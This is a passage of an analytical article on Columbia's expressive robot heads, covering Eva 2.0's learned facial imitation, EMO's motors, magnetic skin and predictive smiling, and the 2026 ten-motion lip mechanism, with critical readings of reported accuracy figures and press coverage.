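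Five positions on ten motors allow 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, so the babbling sampled at most 0.16 percent of them. Random samples cover the parts of a face much better than whole faces, however. Each position of a given motor occurs in about 2,800 of the 14,000 training examples, and each pair of positions for two given motors occurs in about 560. For any particular face, on average about one training example matches it in at least eight of the ten motors. The training data therefore include plenty of evidence about what each cord does, but less about how several neighbouring cords act together on the same patch of skin.

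Eva first moved at random, and the networks learned from the recordings afterwards. Evarts writes that Eva learned "by trial and error from watching videos of itself", which is right about the videos but not about the trial and error, because the robot did not attempt an expression, check the result and correct itself.

Chen told ASME that the robot never sees a human face during training. This is true of the two networks the team trained, but the system also depends on OpenPose, which could already find landmarks on human faces. The method is useful because nobody had to show the robot the correct commands for a person's smile.

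Zhu and colleagues argue that many of the random faces look uncanny, and that a robot that learns from them will inevitably look uncanny too. For Rena, they wrote rules that keep the eyes moving together, let the eyebrows frown or rise but not both, and allow only one mouth action at a time.

"Inevitably" seems too strong. An inverse model trained on a grotesque face does not produce one unless the target picture requires it. Rules do avoid using training data on faces that nobody will want, but they also remove combinations that people make. The first Eva's recipe for fear, for example, both raises the eyebrows and draws them down.

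### How accurate were the commands?

The team first tested the networks separately. The generative network's pictures were closer to the real photographs than randomly chosen photographs of the robot were, with a pixel distance of 3.47 × 10⁻⁵ against 6.47 × 10⁻⁵ and a landmark distance of 0.46 against 0.84. But random photographs are an easy baseline to beat. The still photograph that the network receives would have been a harder one, because a network could score fairly well by hardly changing it.

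The inverse network predicted the correct position for 75.86 percent of motors when given real photographs of the robot. Guessing would be right about 20 percent of the time.

Its accuracy fell to 54.57 percent on generated pictures, which it has to use when the robot copies a person. The table compares this full pipeline with several simpler methods. Command distance measures how far the chosen positions are from the correct ones, so lower is better.

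| Method | Command accuracy | Command distance |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse network on real photographs | 75.86% | 0.53 |
| Full pipeline: generated picture, then inverse network | 54.57% | 0.83 |
| Generated picture, then a barely trained inverse network | 53.48% | 0.98 |
| One network straight from landmarks to motors | 52.81% | 1.03 |
| Commands of the most similar recorded face, matched by the input landmarks | 49.3% | 0.98 |
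| Commands of the most similar recorded face, matched by the generated picture's landmarks | 45.74% | 1.06 |
| Generated picture, then an untrained inverse network | 30.34% | 1.39 |

The direct network is the most important comparison. Chen justifies the two stages by the lack of examples that pair human faces with robot commands, but the babbling data already pairs the robot's landmarks with its commands. The direct method trains a single network on those pairs and then gives it a person's rescaled landmarks. The generated picture is therefore optional, and worth including only if it improves the results.

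The pipeline is 1.76 percentage points more accurate than the direct network, or about one more correct motor in every six expressions. It is 1.09 points more accurate than the inverse network, which had only about 100 rounds of adjustment. The team trained each model three times and found very little variation between runs, so these leads are probably repeatable. They are still small for a method that needs a second network and has to generate a whole image.

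Switching from real photographs to generated pictures lowered the barely trained network's score by only about three points, from 56.40 percent, but lowered the fully trained network's score by 21 points. Most of the accuracy gained from longer training seems to depend on details that the generated pictures do not reproduce well enough. Training the inverse network on both real and generated pictures might have helped, but the experiments did not include that.

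The pipeline's advantage is clearer in command distance than in accuracy. If a motor should be at 0.5, accuracy counts 0.75 and 1 as equally wrong, while distance counts 1 as the larger error. The pipeline's distance is 15 percent lower than the barely trained network's and 19 percent lower than the direct network's. Since all three get about the same number of motors right, the pipeline's wrong positions must be closer to the right ones.

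Chen does not give the formula for command distance. If it is the straight-line distance between two lists of ten numbers, which fits the reported values, a wrong motor is typically off by about one and a half positions in the two-stage pipeline and almost two in the direct network. On a face, that difference could make a smile plainly wrong rather than slightly too wide. The case for the pipeline therefore depends more on the size of its mistakes than on their number.

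An untrained network should be right about 20 percent of the time, but the one in the table scored 30.34 percent. Some positions may have been more common than others in the test data. Chen does not discuss the higher score, but it suggests that 30 percent is a better baseline than 20 for judging the other methods.

Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence that the landmarks limited accuracy. Based on their reading of Eva's approach, they trained a simple network to map Rena's landmarks directly to its servos, and its average error was 17 percent. A similar network had an error of 5 percent when it instead received 52 measurements of facial movements, such as how far the jaw is open. Their more elaborate network reduced the error to 4.4 percent, so nearly all the improvement came from changing the input. This test is relevant to Eva 2.0's direct network, but it did not include the generated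 picture.

Their comparison of Rena with an "Eva Method" is much weaker. They report that Rena does better, but the distances they give for the Eva Method, 3.47 and 0.46, are exactly the generative network's scores from the 2021 experiments, which used pictures of a different robot. The comparison therefore cannot show which method would do better on the same face.

A more basic objection applies to every number in the table. Chen, Gao and colleagues point out, about the method behind EMO's 2024 smile, that a small error in the commands does not guarantee a similar expression. The same is true of Eva 2.0, whose inverse network also learned only to match commands. Two wrong motor settings might cancel each other out in the skin, and one small error at the corner of the mouth might spoil a smile.

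The Pengrui team added a network that predicts their robot's expression from its commands, and trained the system to reduce error in the expression as well as in the commands. But their main numerical test of the whole system still measures error in the commands rather than in the expression.

### Copying real people

The correct commands were known only for the robot's own recorded faces, so command accuracy could be tested only on those. The percentages therefore measure how well the software can recover a face the robot has already made, not how well it copies a person.

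The team tested Eva 2.0 on 380 pictures of people with pronounced expressions. Some came from the MMI Facial Expression database, which Zhu and colleagues describe as more than 2,900 videos and still images of 75 people, and others came from online videos. The team did not use any of these pictures to train the two networks.

The number of people in the test is unclear. The introduction says the method works across 12 human subjects and nearly 400 expressions, but the description of the experiment lists eight subjects in ten video clips. One passage seems to count only the people in the online videos, so four more could have come from the database. However, the results section gives eight as the total for all 380 pictures, and the thesis repeats both numbers without explaining the difference. Either way, the group is small, and many of the 380 pictures must show the same people at different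 moments.

The physical robot carried out the commands for these pictures, and the team compared the landmarks on its face with the person's rescaled landmarks. The robot's expressions were closer to the person's than a random baseline was, and photographs of the robot beside the people it copied show recognisable matches. This is the most direct evidence that the imitation worked, but random faces are again an easy comparison. The team did not report running the direct network on the physical robot, so the test cannot show whether the generated picture improved the copies. They also did not report asking viewers to name the robot's expressions or judge the likeness.

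Chen and colleagues report a response time within 0.18 seconds, which they describe as fast enough to react in real time. That allows five or six responses a second. They do not say whether the figure includes the time the motors need to move the skin. Even with instant motors, the robot could only copy an expression that had already begun. The software also chose a face for one picture at a time, without information about the faces before or after it, whereas a talking robot has to move its mouth continuously, in time with the sound.

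According to Evarts, the researchers consider mimicry "a far cry" from how people communicate with their faces. A person who sees someone crying does not usually copy the expression exactly. Chen told ASME that the lab was already working on responses beyond imitation, such as showing sympathy when someone looks sad, and wanted the robot to learn social norms by interacting with people.

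## EMO's 26 motors and magnetic skin, 2024

A robot needs its own view of a person and a face that moves promptly and predictably to respond to an expression as it forms. Eva 2.0 had no camera in its head, and its cords could only pull. The lab presented EMO in March 2024 with cameras in its eyes, separate motors for the two sides of its face, and skin attached with magnets.

EMO's hardware is harder to reconstruct than Eva's. The Creative Machines Lab published designs for both Evas and includes Eva, but not EMO, in the open-source menu on its website. Hu's data deposit for EMO lists training data, trained networks and software, but no mechanical drawings. The freely available evidence is mainly the paper's abstract, Columbia's announcement, press reports and a description by a rival team.

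### Counting the motors

The total number of motors is the best-documented figure. The abstract of *Human-robot facial coexpression* gives 26 degrees of freedom, and Evarts gives 26 actuators. Since the numbers match, each motor presumably drives a separate movement. In both Evas, by contrast, two motors worked together to open the jaw.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Develop Horrifying Face-Mimicking Robot* gives the fullest breakdown of the motors, quoting the paper. Three motors move the neck and one moves the jaw. Most of the motors are "symmetrically distributed". If the 26 include the neck motors, the remaining 22 move the eyes, eyelids, eyebrows, cheeks and lips.

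The total of 26 motors probably includes those in the neck, though Gizmodo does not say so outright. Bild's *Emo-tional Intelligence in Robots*, also a secondary account, counts tilting and rotating the head among the movements of the 26 actuators. The arithmetic slightly supports this. Without the three neck motors and the one jaw motor, 22 remain, which can form 11 left-right pairs. If the neck motors were extra, 25 would remain after removing the jaw motor, and at least one would have no partner. That is possible, since only "most" of the motors are symmetrical, so the point isn't settled.

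If three of EMO's 26 motors move the neck, at most 23 can be in the face, so the common description of 26 motors beneath the skin is doubtful. Science News' *This robot can tell when you’re about to smile — and smile back* puts 26 actuators underneath EMO's face, and New Atlas' *Lip-syncing robot watches your face to speak like you* puts the same number beneath the skin of the 2026 head. Bild also places all 26 below the skin, just after including the head's tilt among the movements.

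Not all of the 23 motors can move the skin directly, because some must turn the eyeballs and one opens the jaw. Eva had five motors for its eyes and eyelids, and Eva 2.0 had six. If EMO has about as many, an estimated 16 or 17 are left for the skin.

For comparison, the robot face that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Morpheus* has 33 motors: four for the eyebrows, six for the eyes and eyelids, 16 for the mouth and jaw, four for the nose and cheeks, and three for the neck. None of the accounts of EMO breaks down its 22 motors this way, so any figure for its eyebrows or cheeks would be a guess.

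Hu's deposit includes the trained network that turns facial landmarks into motor commands. Counting its outputs would show how many separate commands the software sent, but perhaps not how many motors received them. The robot made only symmetrical faces while collecting data, so one output could control both a motor on the left and the matching motor on the right.

Two other figures in the press are wrong. Gizmodo counts the same devices twice when it lists "26 different motors and 26 actuators", because the motors are the actuators. Live Science says each of the 26 motors has up to ten degrees of freedom, but a servo motor turns about one axis and so has only one. The ten degrees of freedom are those of the whole mouth of the 2026 head.

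### Rigid parts instead of cords

Zhang and colleagues describe EMO as "rigid-driven", meaning that solid parts carry the motors' movement to the skin. They are a rival team but had no obvious reason to get this wrong. The 2026 paper by Hu and colleagues is consistent with their description, since it cites the papers on Eva and Eva 2.0 but not the one on EMO when it discusses the limits of cable-driven faces.

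A rigid mechanism moves along a well-defined path, so a given motor angle puts its end in nearly the same place each time. However, its solid parts need room to swing, and there is little room inside a skull. A cord can bend around other parts and takes up hardly any space, but it is harder to control precisely.

In Morpheus, Zhang and colleagues use rigid mechanisms to move the eyebrows, eyes and mouth, and strings to move the nose and cheeks, where space is tightest. They argue that fully rigid faces struggle with subtle movements of the nose and cheeks. This is a plausible weakness of EMO, although the argument also favours their own design. The expressions Hu listed for Science News were smiling, raising the eyebrows and frowning, which don't require the nose to move, so they don't help much in judging whether EMO has this weakness.

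### Thirty magnets

According to Gizmodo, 30 magnets attach EMO's silicone skin to its face. At most 22 motors could move the skin, so there cannot be exactly one magnet per motor. Several magnets may share one attachment point, or some may hold the edge of the skin against a fixed part of the skull. The 30 magnets may also be 15 facing pairs, with one magnet of each pair on the skin and the other on the mechanism.

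The clearest description of the attachment comes from the 2026 head, for which Hu and colleagues superglued small magnetic connectors to the skin around the mouth. The connectors snap onto four holders on the mechanism, apparently one each for the upper lip, the lower lip and the two corners of the mouth. When a motor moves a holder outwards, the holder pushes the connector and the skin with it. When the holder moves back, the magnet has to pull the skin along, so its grip limits how hard the mechanism can pull. The grip must also be weak enough for a person to peel the skin off by hand.

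A removable skin speeds up redesign because builders can't work out the shape of a soft mouth entirely on paper. Hu and colleagues explain that a soft face needs its positions corrected repeatedly before the mouth looks right. If one corner sits too high, the builder can take off the skin, adjust the part behind it and put the skin back to check the result.

The same check was a long job on the first Eva. Faraj and colleagues instruct builders to fit the mask before closing the top of the skull, so removing the mask would mean opening the skull, unscrewing 24 wires and later threading each one back.

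Refitting the wires also disturbs their calibration. Each wire has a zero point, the motor position at which the wire is just taut and the skin is still at rest. On Eva, this depends on where along the wire the builder tightens the screw. If a wire is three millimetres too long, the servo has to take up that slack before the skin moves, which uses a fifth of Eva's maximum pull of 15 millimetres. If it is too short, it pulls on the skin when the face should be neutral.

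Each of Eva's servos pulled two wires, so if the left wire was slightly longer than the right, the smile came out lopsided and no command could correct it. Hu and colleagues say cable-driven faces are slow to redesign because of zero-point calibration. A rigid holder has no slack to adjust, so the connector returns to almost the same place each time it snaps on.

This consistency matters for learning as well as for repairs. With magnets, a trained model should avoid the trouble that loose threads caused in Di and Peng's copy of Eva, at least when the same skin goes back on. A new skin is less certain to work with the same model, because its connectors may sit a millimetre or two from the old positions, or its silicone may be slightly thicker.

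None of these accounts reports how well a trained model works after the skin is replaced. If it works badly, the robot can retrain it by repeating the few hours of random movements.

Gizmodo quotes the team as saying that the removable skin could also be replaced with "alternative designs" to change the robot's appearance. EMO's 2024 skin was blue, like Eva's, for much the same reason. Hu told Science News that people who expect a robot to look human will always find some difference, but that they can "think about it as a new species" if its face is blue.

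Interchangeable skins would also allow a good test of the uncanny valley. Researchers could put a blue skin and a flesh-coloured one on the same mechanism, run the same movements and ask viewers which face looks eerier. When researchers compare different robots, the colour, shape and motion usually all differ.

### Left and right

Unlike the two Evas, EMO has paired motors on the left and right sides of its face, and each motor can take its own command. Equal commands produce a symmetrical expression, while unequal ones can raise a single eyebrow or one corner of the mouth.

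EMO's motors and actuators are the same devices, but Gizmodo writes that the motors create symmetrical expressions and the actuators create less symmetrical ones. The phrase "symmetrically distributed" more likely describes where the motors are placed than what they can do.

Separate motors are useful even for an ordinary smile. If the silicone is a little stiffer on the left, the software can turn the left motor slightly further to even out the expression.

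The 2024 smile experiment made little use of this freedom, however, because the robot had trained only on symmetrical faces. If 22 motors form 11 pairs and both motors in each pair receive the same command, the software needs only 11 values plus one for the jaw. That is close to the ten values Eva 2.0 varied during its data collection.

The restriction makes learning far easier. With five settings per motor, as in Eva 2.0, 12 separate values allow about 244 million combinations, while controlling all 23 face and jaw motors separately would allow about 12 quadrillion. The restriction was sensible for smiles, which are mostly symmetrical, but the learned control covered much less than the hardware could do.

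### Cameras in the pupils

EMO has a high-resolution colour camera in the pupil of each eye, which Evarts says lets it make eye contact. Each camera points wherever its eye points, so if the software turns the eyes to centre a person's face in the picture, the robot is looking at that person.

If the camera were on a table or on the robot's forehead, the software would have to work out where the person is and then calculate the correct angle for each eye. A small error would make the robot look past the person. Cameras in the eyes avoid that calculation, but the whole picture shifts whenever the eyes turn. The software must distinguish this shift from movement of the person's face, especially when detecting the first faint signs of a smile.

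EMO's eye cameras cannot see its own face without a mirror, so the team recorded the random movements with an outside camera, an Intel RealSense D435i. According to Hu, they cropped the pictures to 480 by 320 pixels. Chen and colleagues had used the same camera model and picture size for Eva 2.0, so this part of the method changed much less than the head did.

Zhang and colleagues also put miniature cameras in Morpheus's eyes to detect faces, and linked the eyeballs so that they always turn together. It is unclear from the accounts of EMO whether its eyes can turn separately, as Eva's could from side to side.

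### Why 26 motors against 25 is misleading

The table compares the three heads. The figures for EMO are based on the assumption that the 26 motors include those in its neck. Eva 2.0's total comes from adding up its parts.

| | Eva (2020) | Eva 2.0 (2021) | EMO (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All motors | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| Neck | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Jaw | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Eyes, eyelids and skin | 17 (5 for eyes and eyelids, 12 for skin) | 16 (6 for eyes and eyelids, 10 for skin) | 22 (division unknown) |
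| What moves the skin | steel wires that pull | nylon cords that pull | rigid parts |
| Left and right sides of the skin | move together | move together | can move separately |
| Cameras in the head | none | none | one in each pupil |

EMO has only one more motor than the first Eva, but it distributes its motors differently. Eva used almost a quarter of its motors to hold and move its neck, which gave the neck six degrees of freedom, more than a conversation normally requires. EMO uses three motors for the neck and one for the jaw, four fewer than Eva used for those parts. Together with the additional motor, that leaves 22 for the eyes, eyelids and skin, up from 17 in Eva.

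The number of attachment points is also a poor guide. Eva's 12 skin servos pulled 24 points, possibly more than EMO's motors move, but always in mirrored pairs. EMO has the advantage of controlling the two sides of the face separately and not depending on slack cords. Comparing EMO's 26 motors with Eva 2.0's ten skin motors would exaggerate the change, because the ten exclude the motors for Eva 2.0's eyes, jaw and neck.

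### Is the 2026 head the same machine?

For the robot in the 2026 paper, the total of 26 motors comes from Columbia Engineering's announcement, which mentions "26 facial motors." In the paper, Hu and colleagues count only the ten degrees of freedom of the lips and jaw, and the data they released with it give the same figure. Neither the paper nor the announcement uses the name EMO.

Both heads have a soft silicone skin attached by magnets, cameras in the eyes and the same published number of motors, but the mouth appears to have changed. In 2024, Science News reported that EMO had no voice and that its lips needed work. The 2026 head has a microphone, a loudspeaker and lips that can push forward. Hu and colleagues also credit four people not listed on the 2024 paper with supporting work on hardware and software, which suggests that the team built something new.

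The matching total is weaker evidence than it seems. If three of the 26 motors in the 2024 head move the neck, at most 23 are "facial motors". Either the 2026 head has more motors in its face, or the announcement loosely counted every motor in the head as facial. The second explanation seems more likely, but a rebuilt mouth could also have changed the total without anyone updating the published number.

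The Creative Machines Lab's statement that EMO sings about its experiences "as a new robot" describes the theme of the songs and is poor evidence about the hardware. The lab most likely kept the name and general design and rebuilt the mouth, although none of these sources confirms which parts it reused. The magnetic skin would have made such a rebuild fairly easy.

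## EMO learns to smile at the same time as a person, 2024

A robot that copies a smile has to see it, process the image and then move its skin, so the copy always comes late. Eva 2.0 had this problem however closely it matched the expression. *Human-robot facial coexpression* calls delayed mimicry "disingenuous" and proposes that a robot should predict the person's expression and make it at the same moment, which the team calls co-expression.

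The team argues in the paper, as quoted by the news site Quartz, that two people who smile at the same time have probably each guessed the other's state of mind in advance. Neither could have waited to see the other's smile, so the timing is a sign of understanding.

People sometimes smile this way too. *Predictive and Reactive Mechanisms in Smile Reciprocity* reports that people in natural conversations anticipated a substantial share of their partners' genuine smiles but almost none of the polite ones. In a second experiment, participants saw a genuine or a polite smile whenever they answered correctly. Sensors recorded their facial muscles responding in advance only to the genuine smiles. The proposed explanation is that people learn to expect genuine smiles because they are more rewarding.

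Co-expression therefore has a basis in human behaviour, but only for some smiles. People can also draw on what someone is saying, such as a joke nearing its punchline, while EMO could use only the person's face.

### From nine frames to a motor command

EMO uses two neural networks. One predicts the expression a person is about to make, and the other computes the motor commands for EMO's own expression. The dataset Hu released with the paper shows what goes into each network.

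The prediction network receives nine successive video frames. For each frame it gets the horizontal and vertical positions of 113 facial landmarks, which makes 9 × 2 × 113 = 2,034 numbers. It returns the landmarks of the expression it expects. If L₁ to L₉ are the landmarks in the nine frames, L* the predicted landmarks and *a* the motor commands, the whole process is

L* = P(L₁, …, L₉), then *a* = G(L*)

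where P is the prediction network and G is the inverse model.

Eva 2.0 worked from one picture at a time, and a single picture of a slightly raised mouth corner could come from the beginning or end of a smile. Nine frames show which way the corner is moving and how fast. Hu does not give the frame rate, but at 30 frames a second, a common speed for video, nine frames would span a little over a quarter of a second.

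The prediction network is trained on pairs of early landmarks and target landmarks. The target landmarks presumably come from later in the same video, in which case nobody has to label anything as a smile. Science News reports that there were nearly 800 training videos, and Evarts says training took a few hours.

Tomorrow's World Today reports that the videos came from YouTube and showed people making faces. It is a weak source, since it also gives EMO 24 motors instead of 26. If the report is right, it matters because people who make faces for a camera tend to exaggerate, and a network trained on them may miss the small, half-finished smiles of ordinary conversation.

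The inverse model learned from EMO's own random movements. It converts landmarks directly to commands, without the intermediate generated picture that Eva 2.0 used. The direct method did slightly worse in the Eva 2.0 experiments, but skipping the picture helps when the robot has less than a second to respond.

The paper calls this network a self-model, but the abstract's fuller phrase, "inverse kinematic facial self-model", is more accurate.

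Hu's description of the data leaves out a step. The predicted landmarks belong to a human face, but the inverse model was trained on a robot's, so EMO must need some conversion like Eva 2.0's rescaling.

### The timing of one smile

The main result is that EMO can predict a smile about 839 milliseconds before the person smiles. Smiles form at different speeds, so this is presumably an average.

The 839 milliseconds "before the person smiles" most likely run from the first detectable movement to the fully formed smile. According to Jack (2024), in *Teaching robots the art of human social synchrony*, a commentary in the same journal, the prediction depends on early facial movements such as the corners of the mouth rising, which are already part of a smile. EMO detects a smile that has barely begun and predicts how it will develop. Evarts writes that it observes tiny changes as people "begin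 to form an intent to smile", which goes too far, because the network receives positions of points on a face and has no access to intentions.

The table compares the timing of one smile for a robot that predicts it and a robot that waits for the full smile before copying it. Only the 839 milliseconds come from the EMO paper. The 180 milliseconds for computing are taken from Eva 2.0's response time, and the 400 milliseconds for the motors are an assumption.

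| Time from the person's full smile | Robot that predicts | Robot that copies |
|---|---|---|
| −839 ms | predicts the smile from the last nine frames | detects no smile yet |
| −659 ms | has its commands ready | |
| −400 ms | starts its motors | |
| 0 ms | completes its smile | detects the smile |
| +180 ms | | has its commands ready and starts its motors |
| +580 ms | | completes its smile |

With these figures, the predicting robot has about a quarter of a second to spare. If it started its motors as soon as the commands were ready, it would finish smiling before the person did, so the software has to wait or slow the motors down. Slowing them down might make the smile look creepy, as Mori reported of the Osaka robot's smile at half speed. Waiting seems better, because the software can use the extra time to check newer frames and cancel the smile if the person's mouth relaxes.

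EMO probably needs less computing time than the table allows. Jack writes that the team adapted the system to run on lightweight computers, which leaves processing power for other functions such as speaking and listening.

A copying robot could copy each frame as it arrives instead of waiting for the full smile, but it would still trail the person by the time it takes to compute and move. A figure in Jack's commentary, adapted from the paper, shows this delay in four steps over one second. In the third step, at 0.67 seconds, the predicting robot's face matches the person's, but the copying robot's still doesn't.

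Evarts's announcement opens with a robot smiling first and a person smiling back. The paper's robot instead joins a smile that the person has already started, and nothing in its two networks would make it smile at a neutral face.

### Right about 70 percent of the time

The abstract gives the lead time but no accuracy rate. Science News reported that the researchers ran thousands of tests on hundreds of videos not used for training, and that EMO correctly predicted the expression and made it in sync more than 70 percent of the time. That rate covers facial expressions in general, so the rate for smiles may differ.

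It is hard to say how good 70 percent is, because the figure depends on the limit chosen for how close the network's output positions must be to the real ones to count as correct. A looser limit makes 70 percent easier to reach.

The rate is also hard to judge without a baseline. The most useful one would be a robot that copies the landmarks in the latest frame, since the case for prediction depends on doing better than copying. If most of the test videos showed broad smiles, a program that always predicted a smile would also score well. Neither Evarts nor Science News reports a comparison with either method.

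Up to three in ten attempts went wrong, a figure that combines missed smiles with predicted smiles that never came. The kind of error matters as much as the number. EMO can still copy a missed smile late, as Eva 2.0 would have done, which is awkward. A false prediction makes it smile at someone who isn't smiling, which could be much worse if that person has just shared bad news.

False alarms are also likely to be more common in conversation than in videos of people making expressions. Speech moves the mouth constantly, and the "ee" in "cheese" draws its corners back much as a smile does. A person may talk for a minute without smiling, and the network has to avoid predicting a smile at any point in that time.

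### Does it feel more genuine?

According to the abstract, co-expression "feels more genuine" than delayed mimicry because it requires the robot to infer the person's emotional state correctly. The experiments described in the abstract and Science News instead measured how early and how accurately the system could predict a face's movement. Neither the abstract nor the announcement mentions anyone rating an interaction with EMO, and Jack treats the reaction of human partners as an open question.

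The reason given for the claim is also doubtful, because the prediction network never infers an emotion. It would predict a bitter or nervous smile in the same way as a happy one if the landmarks moved alike. A person might still feel understood when EMO smiles at the right moment, but that feeling would rest on a mistake about what the robot had inferred.

Research on human pairs gives the claim some indirect support. In *The subjective value of genuine smiles guides real-world social behaviour*, Heerey, Clerke and colleagues (2024) analysed 131 pairs of students who talked for five minutes over Zoom and then rated how smooth and natural the conversation had felt. The faster one student returned the other's genuine smiles, the better the other rated the conversation. This is a correlation, and the causation may partly run the other way, since people who are getting on well probably smile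 back sooner.

Even people smile simultaneously only some of the time. Heerey and colleagues write that both partners anticipate a genuine smile, which sometimes leads them to smile almost together. If a slightly late smile is also normal between people, a robot's late smile may look false for reasons besides the delay.

Heerey and colleagues note that polite smiles form more quickly than genuine ones, so EMO would have less warning of them. And if people hardly ever anticipate a polite smile, a robot that smiled at the same time as every one would be behaving unlike a person.

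In the announcement, Hu told Evarts that real-time co-expression "not only improves the interaction quality" but also helps to build trust. In the paper's abstract, the team says only that it believes co-expression "could improve human-robot interaction", which is as much as the evidence supports.

### What outsiders made of it

Chaona Chen, who studies human-robot interaction at the University of Glasgow, told Science News that many people are disappointed by how limited social robots are when they first meet one, and that improving robots' expressions in real time is important. Her comments support the choice of problem more than EMO's particular solution.

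Rachael Jack, a psychologist at the same university, was more enthusiastic. She called the method "simple and elegant" and thought such skills could radically improve trust and rapport between people and robots. But she wrote that their success depends on how people perceive them, and asked whether something might still be "off".

Because researchers can control EMO's expressions precisely, Jack proposed varying one feature at a time, such as when a smile starts or which parts of the face move, and measuring how much people trust the robot or engage with it. To test the paper's central claim directly, an experiment could have EMO make the same smile at the same moment as the person, half a second later or a full second later. Participants would rate each version without knowing which one they had seen. The experiment could also include a version in which EMO smiles at random moments, to check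 whether people simply like a robot that smiles a lot.

She also pointed out that conversation involves much more than facial expressions. People nod, say "uhm", look away and gesture, and a robot would have to coordinate all of this with its face.

Journalists who watched the team's video mostly reacted to how the smile looked. Futurism's *Bit Eating Grin* called it a "horrific imitation" of a human one. TechRadar's *Expression-matching robot will haunt your dreams* said that EMO's face changed as rapidly as the researcher's and came close to recognisable expressions, but found its sadness cringeworthy and its surprise haunting. A person whose own smile EMO joins may feel differently from someone watching a video, but these reactions suggest that a smile with the wrong shape is still off-putting when its timing is good.

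Lipson offered his own reaction as evidence on the other side. "I'm a jaded roboticist, but I smile back at this robot," he told New Scientist, in a remark that Futurism repeated. But he had also smiled back at the first Eva, which had no camera and could not time its smile to anyone's, so his reaction to EMO is weak evidence about co-expression.

The team next aimed to add speech. According to Science News, a language model such as ChatGPT could let EMO anticipate a person's reaction from their words as well as their face, and answer aloud. But EMO's lips still needed work before it could talk convincingly. Hu said that robots often move only their jaws when they talk, and that when they do, "People immediately lose interest … and it's really weird."

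## The ten-motion lip mechanism, 2026

The 2026 head's mouth has ten motions, compared with one in a robot that moves only its jaw. Hu and colleagues designed it to form the shapes for 24 consonants and 16 vowels. They describe the mechanism in a few paragraphs and photographs without giving dimensions, so readers have to infer some of its workings.

### Forty sounds and 12 mouth shapes

A phoneme is a unit of speech sound that can distinguish one word from another. Linguists write phonemes between slashes, so "bad" starts with /b/ and "pad" with /p/. A viseme is the visible counterpart of a phoneme. In *Phoneme-to-viseme mappings*, Bear and Harvey (2018) give a working definition of a viseme as a set of phonemes that look identical on the lips.

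The sounds /b/, /p/ and /m/ belong to one viseme because the lips close for all three. The vocal folds behave differently for /b/ and /p/, and air escapes through the nose for /m/, but these differences aren't visible. A robot can therefore use the same mouth shape for all three while its loudspeaker produces the different sounds.

Hu and colleagues sorted their 40 sounds into 12 groups by mouth shape. Forty is about the number of phonemes in English, which they put at 37 to 41. The robot pouts for /w/ and /r/, bites its lower lip for /f/ and /v/, and exposes its upper teeth for /h/, /l/ and /n/. The target of 24 consonants is less demanding than it sounds because many of them share a shape.

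There is no standard number of visemes. *Automatic Viseme Vocabulary Construction to Enhance Continuous Lip-reading* (2017) lists earlier schemes with 11, 13, 16 and 35, and *Decoding visemes* (2017) names the "Disney 12" and a "lip-reading 18" among the most common. For their own groups, Hu and colleagues cite a set of mouth shapes named after the animator Preston Blair. Animation is a sensible source because animators also want a small number of shapes that will convince a viewer, but the target shapes therefore don't come from measurements of people speaking.

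The consonant groups are probably more reliable than the vowel groups. Papadopoulos and Harte (2025) note in *Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* that published schemes mostly agree on consonants and vary more on vowels. The scheme they chose also groups /f/ with /v/ and /r/ with /w/.

A list of fixed shapes also leaves out how some mouth shapes depend on the one before. In a shorthand guide for animators from Ohio State University, the mouth narrows for an "r", whatever its width was, and doesn't change for a hard "g" or "k". The hardware therefore has to move smoothly between any two of the 12 poses, as well as reach each one.

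### Why a jaw is not enough

A single angle describes the position of a hinged jaw, but describing the lips takes several measurements. *Research on the dynamic viseme of the lip shape* records people's lips during speech using the width of the mouth, the height of its opening, the stretch of its corners and how far each lip sticks out. A jaw mainly controls the height. The vowels in "food" and "feed" need a similar, fairly small jaw opening, but the lips are narrow and pushed forward for "food" and spread for "feed".

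Young children's speech shows which sounds can be made mostly with the jaw. Namasivayam, Li-Han and colleagues (2025) write in *The articulatory basis of phonological error patterns in childhood speech sound disorders* that children under two speak mainly by moving the jaw. They can say /b/, because raising the jaw brings the lips together, but they have more trouble with /f/, which requires the lower lip to approach the upper teeth while the upper lip stays out of the way.

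Children begin to move their two lips independently between the ages of two and three. Before that, a child may manage the /f/ in "fan" or "off", where the jaw is opening or closing anyway, but say "pish" for "fish", where the jaw stays nearly still. Vowels in the first year are also mostly unrounded, according to *Speech Sound Disorders in Children*, a review of how children learn to control their mouths.

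If the lips move only with the jaw, closing it brings them together, and the lower lip never reaches the teeth. This is true for both a child and a jaw-only robot, although the child has all the necessary muscles and just can't control them yet, while the robot lacks the parts.

Adults can speak surprisingly well while relying heavily on the jaw. In *Neuromotor Speech Recovery Across Different Behavioral Speech Modifications*, Eshghi, Perry and colleagues (2021) studied seven people with transplanted faces, who used the jaw too much and the lips too little. Two speech therapists rated recordings of their speech on a scale from 0 (normal) to 100. Three who were about three and a half years past surgery scored between 11 and 17, a fairly mild impairment.

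But the test sentence was "Buy Bobby a puppy", whose only consonants are /b/ and /p/, the ones a jaw handles best. The therapists also judged only the sound, so their scores don't measure how natural the mouths looked, which is the main concern with a robot whose voice comes from a loudspeaker.

### Where the ten motions are

Hu and colleagues divide the ten degrees of freedom among four parts of the mouth:

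| Part | Degrees of freedom | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Lip corners | 4, two on each side | backwards and forwards across a plane |
| Upper lip | 3 | up and down, turning outward on the way down |
| Lower lip | 2 | up and down, pivoting outward on the way up |
| Jaw | 1 | open and closed |

The mouth as a whole has ten motions. Live Science's *Creepy humanoid robot face learned to move its lips more accurately* mistakenly attributes ten to each motor. ScienceBlog divides the motions correctly but describes all ten as being "in the lips alone", when one belongs to the jaw.

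ScienceBlog also counts one motor for each motion. That is probably close, but Hu and colleagues give the number of motors only for the corners. The lower lip has a pivot that no motor drives, and if they counted it as one of the lower lip's two degrees of freedom, nine motors would be enough.

They also don't explain how the upper lip's three motions differ. The software's training includes an extra penalty for failing to close the mouth. This penalty applies to only three commands, one each for the upper lip, the lower lip and the jaw. The upper lip's other two motions may therefore tilt or shape it more than they lower it. The public dataset contains the commands, but its description doesn't identify which part each one moves.

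### Two motors for each corner

A single motor with an arm on its shaft can move the corner of the mouth along only one curve, so the robot could not narrow its mouth without also pushing the corners forward by a set amount. A second motor allows the mouth's width and the corners' forward position to change separately.

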